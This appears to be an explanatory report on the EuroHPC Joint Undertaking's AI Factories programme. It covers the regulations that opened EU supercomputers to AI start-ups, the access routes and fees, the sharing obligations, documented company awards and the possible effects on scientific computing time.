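# EuroHPC AI Factories and the opening of Europe's public supercomputers to commercial AI developers

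## What is EuroHPC, and how did it come to serve AI companies?

The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) is the body through which the European Union and participating states buy and share supercomputers. It dates from 2018 and is based in Luxembourg. Its governing board brings together the European Commission, 37 participating states and three private members, according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories/AI Gigafactories* (2026). EuroHPC bought its early machines mainly for research. Since 2024 it has also had the job of supplying computing power to companies that develop AI, particularly start-ups.

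A supercomputer is a very large number of processors wired together closely enough to work on one problem at the same time. Engineers measure its speed by how many floating-point operations (sums and products of numbers with a decimal point) it can do per second. JUPITER, at the Jülich research centre in Germany, can do a billion billion (10^18) per second, which makes it Europe's first "exascale" machine.

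Most of that speed comes from AI accelerators, which are chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), built to quickly do the arithmetic needed to train and use AI. Much of that arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, as is much of the arithmetic in physics, so one chip can do both. EuroHPC JU's *Our Supercomputers* lists applications for JUPITER including training language models, designing materials, building digital twins of the human heart and simulating the global climate.

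Computing time is granted in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one accelerator used for one hour, so a thousand accelerators running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. The size of a training run is measured by the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses. Because chips differ in speed, GPU-hours on different chips are not directly comparable, so analysts convert capacity into H100-equivalents, with one Nvidia H100 accelerator as the unit. An older chip counts as a fraction of an H100-equivalent and a newer chip as more than one.

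It also matters whether the hours are used for training, fine-tuning or inference. Training builds a model by using a huge body of data to adjust the billions of numbers inside it, and a large run can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Fine-tuning trains an existing model a little further on a smaller set of data to suit it to a particular task. Inference is the use of the finished model. Each answer takes little computation, but a popular product keeps requiring computation for as long as people use it.

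### Who pays, who hosts and who gets the time

Under *Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2021), the EU pays part of the purchase price of each EuroHPC machine, and participating states or private partners pay the rest. The regulation set the EU's contribution to EuroHPC at up to €3.08 billion, on condition that the participating states at least matched it. A "hosting entity", typically a national computing centre, houses and runs each machine. It must be in an EU member state and can represent one country or a group of countries that have pooled their money.

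The funders receive computing time in return for their money. The EU's share, called Union access time, is proportional to what the EU paid and cannot exceed 50% of the total. EuroHPC's governing board sets the access rules for that share. The rest belongs to the states that paid for it, and they divide it among themselves. A change in the board's rules therefore directly affects at most half of a machine's computing time.

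Actual spending follows this pattern closely. EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Update*, a set of slides from January 2026, gives the purchase budgets for three groups of machines. The EU paid €240 million of the €510 million for the older petascale and pre-exascale systems (those below 10^18 operations a second). It paid exactly half of the €567.8 million for the exascale programme and €53.6 million (35%) of the €153.1 million for mid-range machines and upgrades.

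LUMI-AI, a supercomputer on order for Kajaani in Finland, shows how the states' half works. The contract is worth €387.8 million including maintenance. EuroHPC pays half and a consortium of Finland, Czechia, Denmark, Estonia, Norway and Poland pays the rest, according to IT-Online's *AMD to power Europe’s next-gen LUMI-AI supercomputer* (2026). IT4Innovations' *Czech Republic Gains Access to One of Europe’s Most Powerful Supercomputers* (2026) gives Czechia's contribution as €7.37 million. That is about 2% of the contract, so Czech users would get about 2% of the machine's time through their national share if time were divided strictly by contribution. They could also apply for Union access time like anyone else in the EU.

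Published totals for EuroHPC's funding differ. *EU orders AI supercomputer from Bull as demand exceeds capacity*, a Reuters report in The Standard from August 2026, puts its budget through 2027 at €8.2 billion. *French supercomputer maker Bull doubles output to boost Europe's AI ambitions*, another from October, puts the EU's commitment for 2021–2027 at €7 billion. EuroHPC's own slides give around €10 billion for supercomputing infrastructure and AI factories over the same years. The three figures presumably count different things, for instance national money or running costs, but none comes with a breakdown that would confirm this.

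### From research mission to AI factories

The 2021 regulation replaced the founding one of 2018 and gave EuroHPC a mission based on research policy. Its first listed objective was to help carry out Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme, and so strengthen Europe's "scientific and technological bases". The preamble listed AI among several related technologies, including big data and cloud computing.

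Still, the Council never reserved the machines for science. EuroHPC's mission already included opening them to "a large number of public and private users". The Council also provided for "industrial-grade" supercomputers, which EuroHPC could buy jointly with private partners and which would meet stricter confidentiality requirements than scientists usually have. It also allowed ordinary commercial use of the Union's share, as long as this use was limited and the companies paid for it. However, the 2021 rules included no special arrangement for AI developers.

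In September 2023 Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, announced that Europe's supercomputers would open to AI start-ups that wanted to train models. The Commission followed in January 2024 with a package of measures. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission launches AI innovation package to support Artificial Intelligence startups and SMEs* reproduces the announcement. Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, promised start-ups and smaller firms "privileged access to the network of European supercomputers". At the same time, Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, launched the "AI factories".

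The legal basis came in mid-2024 with the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2024), which became Regulation 2024/1732. The Council chose to open up EuroHPC's facilities because they housed the EU's most powerful computers. It amended the existing regulation because that regulation did not allow EuroHPC to offer tailored computing power and services for large-scale AI training.

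The amendment created the AI factory as a legal category. An AI factory is a EuroHPC supercomputing centre with a machine suited to AI, a data centre, and staff who help start-ups, industry and researchers use them. The machine can be an existing supercomputer with a section set aside for AI, or a new "AI-optimised supercomputer", which the Council defined as one designed primarily for training large general-purpose models and for emerging AI applications. EuroHPC owns the new machines. The EU pays up to half of the purchase price and up to half of the running costs, including support services. Start-ups and smaller firms get dedicated access.

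Under the most important clause for this report, supercomputers bought or upgraded for AI must be used "primarily" to develop and test large general-purpose models and emerging AI applications, and to develop AI solutions further. Those primary uses also include running large AI algorithms on scientific problems. So since 2024 EuroHPC, which has a research mission, has owned, or been due to own, machines whose main legal purpose is AI development.

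EuroHPC then chose the sites in three rounds:

- The first round produced seven. As DatacenterDynamics' *EuroHPC JU names seven AI factory hosting sites* reported, Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and Sweden were to get new machines, Spain an upgrade of its MareNostrum 5, and Greece a factory tied to DAEDALUS, a supercomputer already planned. The combined EU and national investment came to €1.5 billion.
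- Six more followed in March 2025, in Austria, Bulgaria, France, Germany, Poland and Slovenia. The French and German sites, according to ERA Portal Austria's *EuroHPC JU selects 6 additional AI Factories* (2025), were to work alongside the two exascale machines, Alice Recoque and JUPITER.
- In October 2025 EuroHPC JU (2025) announced the last six, in Czechia, Lithuania, the Netherlands, Poland, Romania and Spain.

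In addition to the 19 AI factories, EuroHPC has selected 13 "AI factory antennas". An antenna is a national support office without its own AI supercomputer. Its staff advise local companies and researchers, and its users get remote access to a partner factory's machine. EuroHPC presents this as a way to cover the continent without buying a dedicated supercomputer for each country.

The latest change to the law is the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), in force since 20 January 2026. In its preamble, the Council conceded that even the most advanced AI factories would be able to develop "mainly middle-range AI models", and it expected the next generation of frontier models to need at least three to four times as many top-end processors as the largest factories have. The regulation therefore created a new category, the AI gigafactory, a planned facility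 of at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. A consortium builds and runs each gigafactory, and public bodies buy computing time from it. EuroHPC opened the tender for gigafactories in July 2026.

The same amendment raised the EU's contribution to EuroHPC to as much as €4.12 billion. It also lets member states convert some of their own time on supercomputers, AI factories or gigafactories into Union access time, which goes primarily to start-ups and smaller firms for research or innovation. The Council also added "security-use" needs to the scientific, societal, environmental and industrial needs that EuroHPC's systems were meant to meet under the 2021 text.

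### How many AI factories have a working machine

Far fewer than 19. The January slides sort the factories by the state of their machines, and later announcements bring that list up to mid-November 2026:

| State of the machine | AI factories | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The supercomputer planned for the factory is in place | JAIF (Germany, JUPITER), Pharos (Greece, DAEDALUS) | 2 |
| The factory offers an existing EuroHPC machine until its new system or upgrade arrives | BSC (Spain), IT4LIA (Italy), LUMI (Finland), L-AIF (Luxembourg), BRAIN++ (Bulgaria), SLAIF (Slovenia) | 6 |
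| The factory is waiting for its machine | AI2F (France), HammerHAI (Germany), PIAST and GAIA AI (Poland), AI:AT (Austria), MIMER (Sweden), RO AI (Romania), NLAIF (Netherlands), CZAI (Czechia), 1HealthAI (Spain), LitAI (Lithuania) | 11 |

EuroHPC JU (2026) announced the inauguration of DAEDALUS, the Greek entry, on 19 October. Both machines in the first row belong to EuroHPC's general supercomputing programme, and AI factories formed around them later. The AI factories programme's own purchases are fifteen new AI-optimised machines and one major upgrade. LUMI-AI, ordered at the end of August 2026, was only the sixth system on order.

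HammerHAI in Stuttgart could be the first of the new ones to start. When EuroHPC JU (2026) described the contract in March, it expected the system to start operating in the second half of the year, so the count of two may already have risen to three or may soon do so. France's Alice Recoque will come later. In November EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) put its arrival in 2027, and Reuters reported deliveries in stages from the end of 2026. EuroHPC JU's press release *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) was therefore premature in counting it among twelve supercomputers "already deployed".

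EuroHPC JU inaugurated a new machine in Sweden, Arrhenius, in September (EuroHPC JU, 2026). Arrhenius is a general mid-range system, and Sweden's MIMER factory is due to receive a separate machine. Italy's factory, in the middle row, has gained LISA since January. LISA is an upgrade to the Leonardo supercomputer and first entered the world rankings in November. The factory's dedicated AI machine is an additional purchase.

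The dates have slipped as well. The first round's five new machines were all due by the end of 2026, but Finland's is now due in the second half of 2027. EuroHPC had planned to deploy the October 2025 group of factories in 2026. Romania's, which is in that group, began work on 1 September 2026 and should have its infrastructure running by the end of 2027, according to Romania Insider's *Romania begins implementing RO AI Factory project*. Meanwhile, companies and researchers share the existing machines. Evangelos Floros, who heads infrastructure at EuroHPC, told reporters in August that the organisation was having to turn down some applications for lack of capacity.

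### Which of these computers are scientific?

The answer would be important under one proposal for governing AI, a production cap, which would be an agreed limit on how many AI accelerators the world's chip plants may make. The cap would aim to slow the growth of the computing power available for AI. No law imposes such a cap, and no states have agreed to one.

A production cap of this kind would also affect climate scientists and materials researchers, because they use the same chips as AI companies. A scientific exemption, which is also only a proposal, would leave research computers outside the cap or give them chips beyond it. Whoever drafted the exemption would need a way to tell which computers are scientific. That would be simple for a machine that ran only climate models, but EuroHPC's machines are harder to classify. Public money pays for them, and research centres run many of them,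 but companies use them too. JUPITER, for example, simulates the Earth's climate, but the cloud company OVHcloud and the Italian start-up Domyn are also using it to try to train AI models of the most advanced class, so it is unclear whether it would qualify for the exemption.

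## Who can use the machines, and what do they pay?

A start-up or small firm can use EuroHPC's supercomputers free of charge to develop AI, and it does not have to publish what it makes. A larger company pays a market price, unless its work is part of an EU-funded research project. These terms apply only to the EU's share of each machine's computing time, not to the states' share.

AI companies now apply for computing time through "access modes" that EuroHPC added to its access policy in April 2025, according to EuroCC's *EuroHPC JU big announcement for Europe's AI ecosystem* (2025). (EuroCC is a network of national centres that help companies and researchers use supercomputers.) Three of the new modes are for industry: Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale. The more computing time a company asks for, the more closely EuroHPC examines the request.

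### From application to running job

The industrial routes are open only to applicants from industry, according to EuroHPC JU's *FAQs*. A company in Ljubljana with fifteen employees that wants to train a model to read engineering drawings, for example, could use them.

The company must also be in an eligible country under EuroHPC's 2021 regulation. For machines acquired under the founding regulation of 2018, eligible countries are EU member states and countries associated with Horizon 2020, the EU's previous research programme. EuroHPC's list for these older machines includes the United Kingdom, Israel, Türkiye and Tunisia. For machines acquired after 2020, the user must be in a member state or a country associated with Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology. The 2021 regulation's articles on access contain no test of who owns a company, so on their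 wording the Slovenian firm would still qualify if most of its investors were American.

*Council Regulation (EU) 2024/1732* (2024), the amendment that created the AI factories, also limits access to AI-optimised and AI-upgraded machines to proposals for "trustworthy and ethical" AI in line with EU values. It defines neither word. A model that reads engineering drawings, for example, should meet this condition easily.

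Playground is the easiest type of access to get. Under EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025), a company picks one machine and can send a brief application at any time. EuroHPC takes applications in order of arrival, without competition between projects, and makes only an eligibility check and a technical check, which together take at most two working days. The allocation lasts one, two or three months. It is small because Playground is meant for trying out models and learning how the system works. Staff at the hosting AI factory help the company get started.

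The company shares the machine with other users. As on other supercomputers, users send jobs to a queue, and scheduling software starts each job when enough accelerators are free. The GPU-hours a job uses count against the company's allocation.

Once its tests work, the company can apply for more computing time. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* offers start-ups and smaller firms with supercomputing experience up to 50,000 GPU-hours on one machine, for at most three months. EuroHPC again takes applications in order of arrival and approves them within four working days. 50,000 GPU-hours would keep about 23 accelerators running continuously for three months. That is useful for fine-tuning an existing model but far too little to train a large general-purpose one.

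Above 50,000 GPU-hours, a company needs Large Scale access, which lasts up to a year according to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Calls*. Bayern Innovativ, Bavaria's innovation agency, lists the options as three, six or twelve months. At this level EuroHPC does choose between projects, and a panel of experts evaluates applications after each of two cut-off dates a month. According to EuroHPC JU's *AI Factories Access Policy*, a set of slides from June 2025, companies that have won a challenge award from the accelerator programme of the European Innovation Council, an EU fund for start-ups, pass without further evaluation and have priority.

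Under EuroHPC's earlier access route for AI projects, reviewers scored each proposal from 0 to 5 on three criteria (EuroHPC JU, 2024). A proposal needed at least 3 on each criterion and at least 10 in total. Proposals that met both thresholds received computing time in order of arrival until that round's supply ran out.

A single Large Scale proposal could request up to 4,644,864 GPU-hours on the accelerator section of MareNostrum 5 in Spain, about 93 times the Fast Lane limit. This figure comes from what appears to be the call's own example, reproduced by Granted AI, a website that lists funding opportunities. The example gives 12 months as the shortest time in which a company could use the maximum. But the machine had only 339,000 GPU-hours a month to offer, so using the maximum would take 13.7 months, which is longer than an allocation can last. At that rate, a company could use at most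 about 4.07 million GPU-hours in a year, and only if no other company received any.

When its allocation ends, the company must send EuroHPC a report. It must also acknowledge EuroHPC's computing time in any related publications and contribute to events that publicise the results. Individual calls can add further conditions.

### How researchers apply

University groups with AI projects apply through a different route, set out in EuroHPC JU's *Call for Proposals for AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects* (2025). This route is also open to public bodies and to companies taking part in research projects funded by Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme. The call had six cut-off dates in 2026. Successful applicants get computing time for six months, starting within a month of the cut-off. Experts judge each proposal on excellence, innovation and impact, and quality of implementation.

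EuroHPC's descriptions differ on how it treats EU-funded projects on this route. Under the call, experts review all proposals. According to EuroHPC JU's June 2025 slides, however, EU-funded research projects pass without further evaluation and take priority over the others.

Four more routes are open to projects that are not mainly about AI. The table below shows their 2026 timetables, as listed by IT4Innovations, the Czech supercomputing centre, alongside those of the AI routes.

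| Route | Intended for | Amount | Length | How and when EuroHPC decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playground | Companies new to supercomputers | Small | 1–3 months | In order of arrival, within 2 working days |
| Fast Lane | Start-ups and smaller firms with some experience | Up to 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 3 months | In order of arrival, within 4 working days |
| Large Scale | Companies with large AI models and applications | Over 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 12 months | Expert panel, after one of two cut-offs a month |
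| AI for Science and Collaborative EU Projects | Researchers, public bodies, companies in EU-funded projects | Varies by machine | 6 months | Expert review, access within 1 month of the cut-off |
| Benchmark | Anyone testing how software performs on a machine | Fixed, small | 3 months | Within 3 weeks |
| Development | Anyone writing or improving code | Fixed, small | 12 months | Within 3 weeks |
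| Regular | Large computing projects | Large | 12 months | Within 4 months of one of two yearly deadlines |
| Extreme Scale | The most demanding, high-impact projects | Very large | 12 months | Within 6 months of one of two yearly deadlines |

Small firms get faster service than academic groups. A start-up can have 50,000 GPU-hours approved within a week, while an academic group with an AI project of the same size may have to wait two months for the next cut-off and then up to another month for access. Groups that need the largest machines for climate or physics wait longer still. The 2026 deadlines for Regular access were 30 March and 4 September, so a group that just missed the second would wait until the following spring if the dates stay similar, and then up to four months for a decision. Some of the difference is due to the size of the requests, since a year-long project on thousands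 of processors takes longer to review than a small one. But Large Scale requests can also run to millions of GPU-hours, and companies can submit those for evaluation twice a month.

A few users do not have to compete for computing time. EuroHPC's governing board can give time to projects it considers strategic for the EU. In October 2026 it endorsed the selection of Destination Earth, the EU's project to build a digital twin of the planet, for time in 2027 and 2028, according to EuroHPC JU's *Documents*, a list of the organisation's decisions. The EU can also request direct access for emergencies, or for work it considers essential to its security and defence.

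### Who uses the time free, and who pays

Under the 2021 regulation, public-sector users pay nothing for Union access time. Companies also pay nothing when they use it for research funded by Horizon Europe or the Digital Europe Programme, or for projects with a Seal of Excellence, a label for good proposals that the EU lacked the budget to fund. For AI start-ups, the most important free category is "private innovation activities of SMEs, where appropriate". The EU's standard definition of an SME is a firm with fewer than 250 staff and either a turnover of up to €50 million or a balance sheet of up to €43 million.

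The calls for AI companies apply this rule. According to LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, the industrial routes are free to "AI SMEs (including startups) for innovation purposes", while other industrial users can pay per use. Under the regulation, the governing board sets the fee, which must follow market prices. The income goes to EuroHPC, which must spend it on its operating costs.

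EuroHPC does not state a monetary value for the free computing time in its calls for AI companies. At an assumed market price of €2 per GPU-hour, a full Fast Lane allocation would be worth €100,000, and the 4.07 million GPU-hours on MareNostrum 5 would be worth about €8 million.

The rules are less clear for a company that outgrows the SME category. In January 2026 the Council of the European Union added private innovation by start-ups and scale-ups (young companies that have grown quickly) to the machines' main uses, which already included private innovation by SMEs. But it did not change the paragraph on free use, which still names only SMEs, so a scale-up with 400 employees would apparently have to pay to develop its own product on the machines. By contrast, the same amendment made the Union's time on the future gigafactories free for scale-ups as well. It also deleted the 2021 requirement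 that use of EuroHPC's machines focus on civilian applications.

Larger companies may eventually get a machine designed for them. The EU pays at most 35% of the purchase price of an industrial-grade supercomputer, and a private consortium pays the rest. EuroHPC JU cancelled its tender for one such machine, INNOVATE, and approved a new tender for an industrial-grade system, in decisions published on 17 November 2026.

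### May a company keep and sell the model it trains?

An SME can almost certainly keep the results of its work on the machines and sell them. The regulation obliges most users of Union access time to take an "open science" approach, which means sharing the knowledge they gain, but the Council exempted SMEs engaged in private innovation. The articles on access do not give EuroHPC or the EU a claim to the results, or stop a company from charging for them. A company has to report to EuroHPC and acknowledge it in related publications, but neither duty requires the company to publish anything or release a model.

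So the firm in Ljubljana could train its model on free public computing time, keep the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) secret and sell access to the finished product. This conclusion is partly an inference, because the articles on access do not mention ownership of trained models, and the terms of a particular call could be stricter. But when the Council of the European Union wanted open results, it wrote that requirement into the law. Its 2026 amendment allows EuroHPC to give free time to European projects developing "open-frontier AI models". EuroHPC chooses the projects through an EU-wide competition, and the winners must make their models widely available to public authorities, scientists and businesses.

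EuroHPC was more restrictive at first. In April 2021, Sweden's competence centre for supercomputing, ENCCS, explained in slides that companies could use all of the research routes if they did open research and published it (ENCCS, 2021). The Council adopted the exemption for SMEs three months later. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to EuroHPC Systems*, the general research routes still require openly available results, and any European organisation, including private companies, can apply.

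Free access probably does not cover running a finished product for paying customers. The regulation does not define "private innovation activities", but it treats them separately from use "for commercial purposes", which companies pay for. Training and testing a new model are innovation in the ordinary sense. Answering customers' queries month after month looks much more like commercial use, and an allocation of at most a year would be too short for such a service anyway. Cases in between, such as a three-month pilot with a single paying customer, are harder to classify.

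Read literally, the regulation applies the open-science rule even to larger companies that pay the market price, because it exempts only SMEs. The Council probably did not intend this, since few companies would pay full price for results they then had to share, and the next article provides for "specific conditions" for paying users.

In practice, a company's size matters more than the purpose of its work. When a firm with 200 employees trains a model to sell, the work counts in law as private innovation and the computing time is free. A firm with 2,000 employees training the same model for the same customers has to pay, because its work counts as commercial use. A rule that used EuroHPC's categories to separate science from commerce would therefore classify a good deal of product development as non-commercial.

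### How much of a machine can companies have?

The Union's access time is limited to 50% on exascale, quantum and AI-optimised machines and 35% on mid-range and industrial-grade ones. The only percentage the regulation sets for companies is a cap on paid commercial use, which cannot take more than 20% of the Union's time on each machine. The Council did not change this article when it amended the regulation in 2024 and 2026.

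The ceiling on free industrial use would be easier to raise than the 20% ceiling, which only the Council could raise. In the June 2025 slides, EuroHPC JU reserved "up to 30%" of its overall share for the industrial AI track (Playground, Fast Lane and Large Scale together) and up to 25% for AI for science. Neither figure is in the regulation, which lets the governing board divide the Union's time and move it between categories of user. The board could therefore raise the 30% ceiling by itself.

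To see what these percentages amount to, take an AI-optimised machine with 10,000 accelerators, half of which the EU has paid for. Running all year without a break, it would supply 87.6 million GPU-hours. The Union's half is 43.8 million, and 30% of that is 13.1 million, so the industrial AI track could take up to 15% of the whole machine. The other ceilings work in the same way:

| Use | Share of Union access time | Share of the whole machine | Accelerators, all year | GPU-hours a year |
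|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Union access time | 100% | 50% | 5,000 | 43.8 million |
| Industrial AI track, at most | 30% | 15% | 1,500 | 13.1 million |
| AI for science, at most | 25% | 12.5% | 1,250 | 11.0 million |
| Paid commercial use, at most | 20% | 10% | 1,000 | 8.8 million |
| Left for other routes if all three ceilings are reached | 25% | 12.5% | 1,250 | 11.0 million |

The 13.1 million GPU-hours would cover about 260 full Fast Lane allocations a year. On a mid-range machine with a Union share of 35%, the ceilings would fall to 10.5% of the whole machine for the industrial track and 7% for paid use. In the same slides, EuroHPC expected the largest AI factories to have around 25,000 advanced AI processors each. If the EU paid for half of such a machine, the industrial track could use up to 3,750 of its processors.

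The slides are unclear on whether paid use counts towards the 30% or comes on top of it. The table assumes it comes on top, which would let companies use up to half of the Union's time through these two channels, or a quarter of the machine. If paid use counts towards the 30%, the most they could use is 15% of the machine.

It is also unclear whether the 30% ceiling applies to each machine separately. EuroHPC's phrase was "overall EuroHPC share", which could mean the Union's combined time on all EuroHPC machines. EuroHPC could then give companies much more than 30% of the Union's time on a machine well suited to AI and less on others. The 2024 requirement to use AI-optimised machines primarily for AI is a reason to favour this reading, because if the ceilings applied to each machine, the two AI tracks together could fill only 55% of the Union's time on those machines.

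These percentages do not limit how the states use their own time. On the example machine, the states hold the other 5,000 accelerators. If they gave all of that time to companies and both of the Union's ceilings for companies were reached, companies would have 75% of the machine. The states are not entirely free to do this, because the regulation's list of main uses covers the whole machine and EU law on State aid restricts public subsidies to companies. But that list includes private innovation by SMEs, start-ups and scale-ups, and it sets no percentages.

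## What have companies done with the computing time, and what has it cost research?

In the publicly documented cases, companies have used EuroHPC's machines mainly to develop language models. The biggest awards are for millions of GPU-hours, and most came with some expectation that the results would be shared. The effect on research is harder to establish. Scientists have probably lost some time on the older machines, which they now share with AI companies. But EuroHPC has also more than doubled its total computing power, which could outweigh the loss.

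EuroHPC's overall figures don show how companies have used the computing time or what research has lost, so individual awards are more informative. By October 2025 EuroHPC had awarded 145,161,896 node-hours to 2,334 projects, an average of about 62,000 each (Wood, 2025, *The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking*). A node is one of the computers that make up a supercomputer, and EuroHPC's nodes with accelerators have about four each. The total doesn't separate companies from universities, or nodes with accelerators from the two-thirds that have none. EuroHPC JU was still giving the same totals in January 2026, so they don't show how use changed over those months either.

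### Four start-ups and 8 million GPU-hours

In November 2023 the European Commission launched the Large AI Grand Challenge, a competition for start-ups that wanted to build large AI models. It received 94 proposals and announced four winners in June 2024, as LUMI reported:

- Lingua Custodia (France) processes text for the finance industry.
- Unbabel (Portugal) combines AI with human translators.
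- Tilde (Latvia) offers machine translation and chatbots, particularly for Baltic and Slavic languages.
- Textgain (Belgium) analyses text for companies and governments, with a focus on hate speech.

The four companies shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours (8.8 million according to The Next Web, 2024) on LUMI and Leonardo, to use over 12 months. An equal split would give each company €250,000 and 2 million GPU-hours. At the €2 per GPU-hour assumed earlier, that computing time would be worth €4 million, or 16 times the cash prize. The real ratio is probably lower because both machines use older chips, but the computing time was clearly the main prize.

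In return, the Commission expected the winners either to release their models under an open-source licence for non-commercial use or to publish their research findings. A company can still make money under either option, by giving the model to researchers and charging businesses for it, or by publishing a paper and keeping the model to itself. All four companies already had products or services that a better model could improve, so the competition in effect subsidised product development in exchange for some public research.

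Lingua Custodia, since renamed Dragon LLM, used the prize and time on Leonardo and JUPITER to develop a new language model design called Dragon, according to the European Commission's *Commission supports breakthrough European AI architecture developed on EuroHPC supercomputers*. JUPITER was not one of the two machines in the original prize, so the company has apparently received more public computing time since. The Commission says Dragon performs well at a lower running cost, which would help the company sell it, but the Commission supported the project and is not a neutral judge of it.

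### One consortium and 2.5% of EuroHPC

EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in February that it was working with the Commission on the second competition, the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, which would support a single winner in training a frontier model. The model had to have more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A private-sector organisation had to lead each bid, although universities could join, according to *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”* by CINECA, the Italian centre that runs Leonardo. Applicants also needed a record of developing models with over 100 billion parameters, which probably ruled out most European AI companies.

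On 19 June the European Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. EuroHPC had 30,324 GPUs in operation in January 2026 and was about to add 27,104. A 2.5% share of these would be about 1,436 GPUs, which would supply roughly 12.6 million GPU-hours over the year. That is more than the four start-ups received combined, and many of the chips are newer. If the 2.5% applies only to the Union's share of the machines, the figure would be about half as large.

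The sharing terms are also stricter than in the first competition. The consortium has to make the finished model freely available to companies as well as researchers, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. Domyn aims its models at regulated industries such as finance and defence, and already offers models of 10 billion to 355 billion parameters through Nvidia. It could still profit from the EUROPA model by selling customised versions or charging for support, although its competitors could do the same. The model is presumably unfinished, since a year of computing time that began after the June decision would run until at least mid-2027.

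### Companies doing research, and research on the industrial route

Outside the two competitions, it is sometimes hard to tell from the type of award whether the work is commercial. EuroHPC gave MultiSynt 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo through Large Scale access, the route for industry's biggest AI projects. This is one of the largest documented awards on an industrial route, but the work looks much more like research than product development. MultiSynt is making an open dataset that supports EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM, two efforts to build open European language models. Its developers use AI models to improve and extend existing text in several European languages, so that other people can train better models on it, according to OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt*.

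Some companies also use the computing time for what looks like ordinary science. Valeria Ospina-Bohorquez of Focused Energy, a German fusion company, won the best user award at EuroHPC's 2025 user conference. IT4Innovations' *Karolina supercomputer users celebrate success at EuroHPC User Days 2025* reported that she had done nuclear fusion research on Karolina in Czechia and Vega in Slovenia. Özgür Uğur of NewMind AI, a Turkish company that built legal AI tools on Karolina, won a best-paper award at the same event. Both projects would count as commercial if classified by type of user, but at least the fusion work would count as science if classified by subject.

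Public bodies train language models on the machines too. The Commission's translation department received 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo from July 2024 to July 2025, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. The department planned to further train Mixtral 8x7B, a model by the French company Mistral, on the EU's archive of translated texts. With four GPUs per node, the award comes to about 200,000 GPU-hours, a tenth of what each Grand Challenge start-up would have received under an equal split.

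The table below puts these awards on a common scale, with a full Fast Lane allocation for comparison.

| Award | GPU-hours | Accelerators running all year | Terms or purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA consortium | Up to about 12.6 million | 1,436 | Open-source model |
| MultiSynt | 3 million | 342 | Open dataset |
| Each Large AI Grand Challenge winner, if split equally | 2 million | 228 | Non-commercial release or published findings |
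| Commission's translation department | About 200,000 | 23 | Model for the EU institutions |
| Full Fast Lane allocation | 50,000 | 6 | No duty on small firms to publish |

These cases are mostly projects that EuroHPC, the Commission or a computing centre chose to publicise, so they are not a representative sample. A small firm that fine-tunes a model through Fast Lane and sells it has no duty to publish, so it may never mention the supercomputer in public. Ordinary product development is therefore probably more common than the well-known awards suggest.

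### Did Mistral train on Leonardo?

Mistral may have used the Leonardo supercomputer for training, but the evidence is weak and doesn't show how many hours it used. In *Which Mistral datacenter was used for training*, niko32 asked users of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and one user suggested Leonardo and linked to Mistral's announcement of an early model, Mistral 7B.

Timothée Lacroix, a co-founder of Mistral, gives a different account in CoreWeave's *Mistral AI Unlocks 2.5x Faster Training Speeds*, where he says that Mistral's models "were trained 100% on CoreWeave infrastructure". CoreWeave is an American company that rents out accelerators, so it had a commercial reason to publish the quotation. It inserted the words "our models" in brackets, which leaves it unclear which models Lacroix meant. Both accounts could be true if Mistral used Leonardo for early work and CoreWeave later.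 Either way, Mistral is a poor example of a company built on public computing time.

### Has research lost computing time?

Companies can take computing time from research only where both use the same machines, as they currently do. In January 2026, six AI factories were "temporarily" offering existing systems: MareNostrum 5, Leonardo, LUMI, MeluXina, Discoverer and Vega. EuroHPC JU has also offered all six to scientists through Regular access, its main route for large research projects. Any time a company uses on these machines is lost to research unless they would otherwise have been idle.

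EuroHPC has turned down applications for lack of capacity, so its supercomputers probably have little idle time. The rejected applications could have come from companies, scientists or both. EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC Access Calls Webinar* (2026) describes the calls as "highly competitive". But scientists were competing for time on large supercomputers long before AI factories existed, so this doesn't show that companies caused the competition.

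Pressure on one machine can also spread to another. According to EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty*, an Italian team training language models on Leonardo planned to continue on Spain's MareNostrum 5 because its allocation was running out and it wanted the Spanish machine's newer chips.

EuroHPC still gives computing time to science. In 2026 it published decisions approving new Extreme Scale projects (the largest scientific ones) in April and November, and new Regular projects in July. These decisions don't show whether the scientific calls have shrunk.

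The documented company awards are small compared with the whole system's capacity. Running continuously, the older machines' 30,324 GPUs could supply about 266 million GPU-hours a year. The first Grand Challenge took 8 million GPU-hours, which is 3% of that total and about 6% of the Union's half. The effect on LUMI and Leonardo was larger, because the four start-ups used only those two machines.

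Research could lose more computing time if companies used everything that EuroHPC's access policy allows them, but there is also more computing power to share now. The older systems had a combined speed of about 900 petaflops (one petaflop is 10^15 operations per second) on Linpack, a standard speed test. EuroHPC expected JUPITER, DAEDALUS and Arrhenius to raise this to about 2,000 petaflops, and all three have now been inaugurated. The table below combines these speeds with the ceilings on company use described earlier. It assumes that the Union holds half of every machine and that paid use comes on top of the 30% for the industrial AI track.

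| Situation | Share of Union time left | Computing power left |
|---|---|---|
| Older machines, no use by companies | 100% | 450 petaflops |
| Older machines, industrial AI track at its ceiling | 70% | 315 petaflops |
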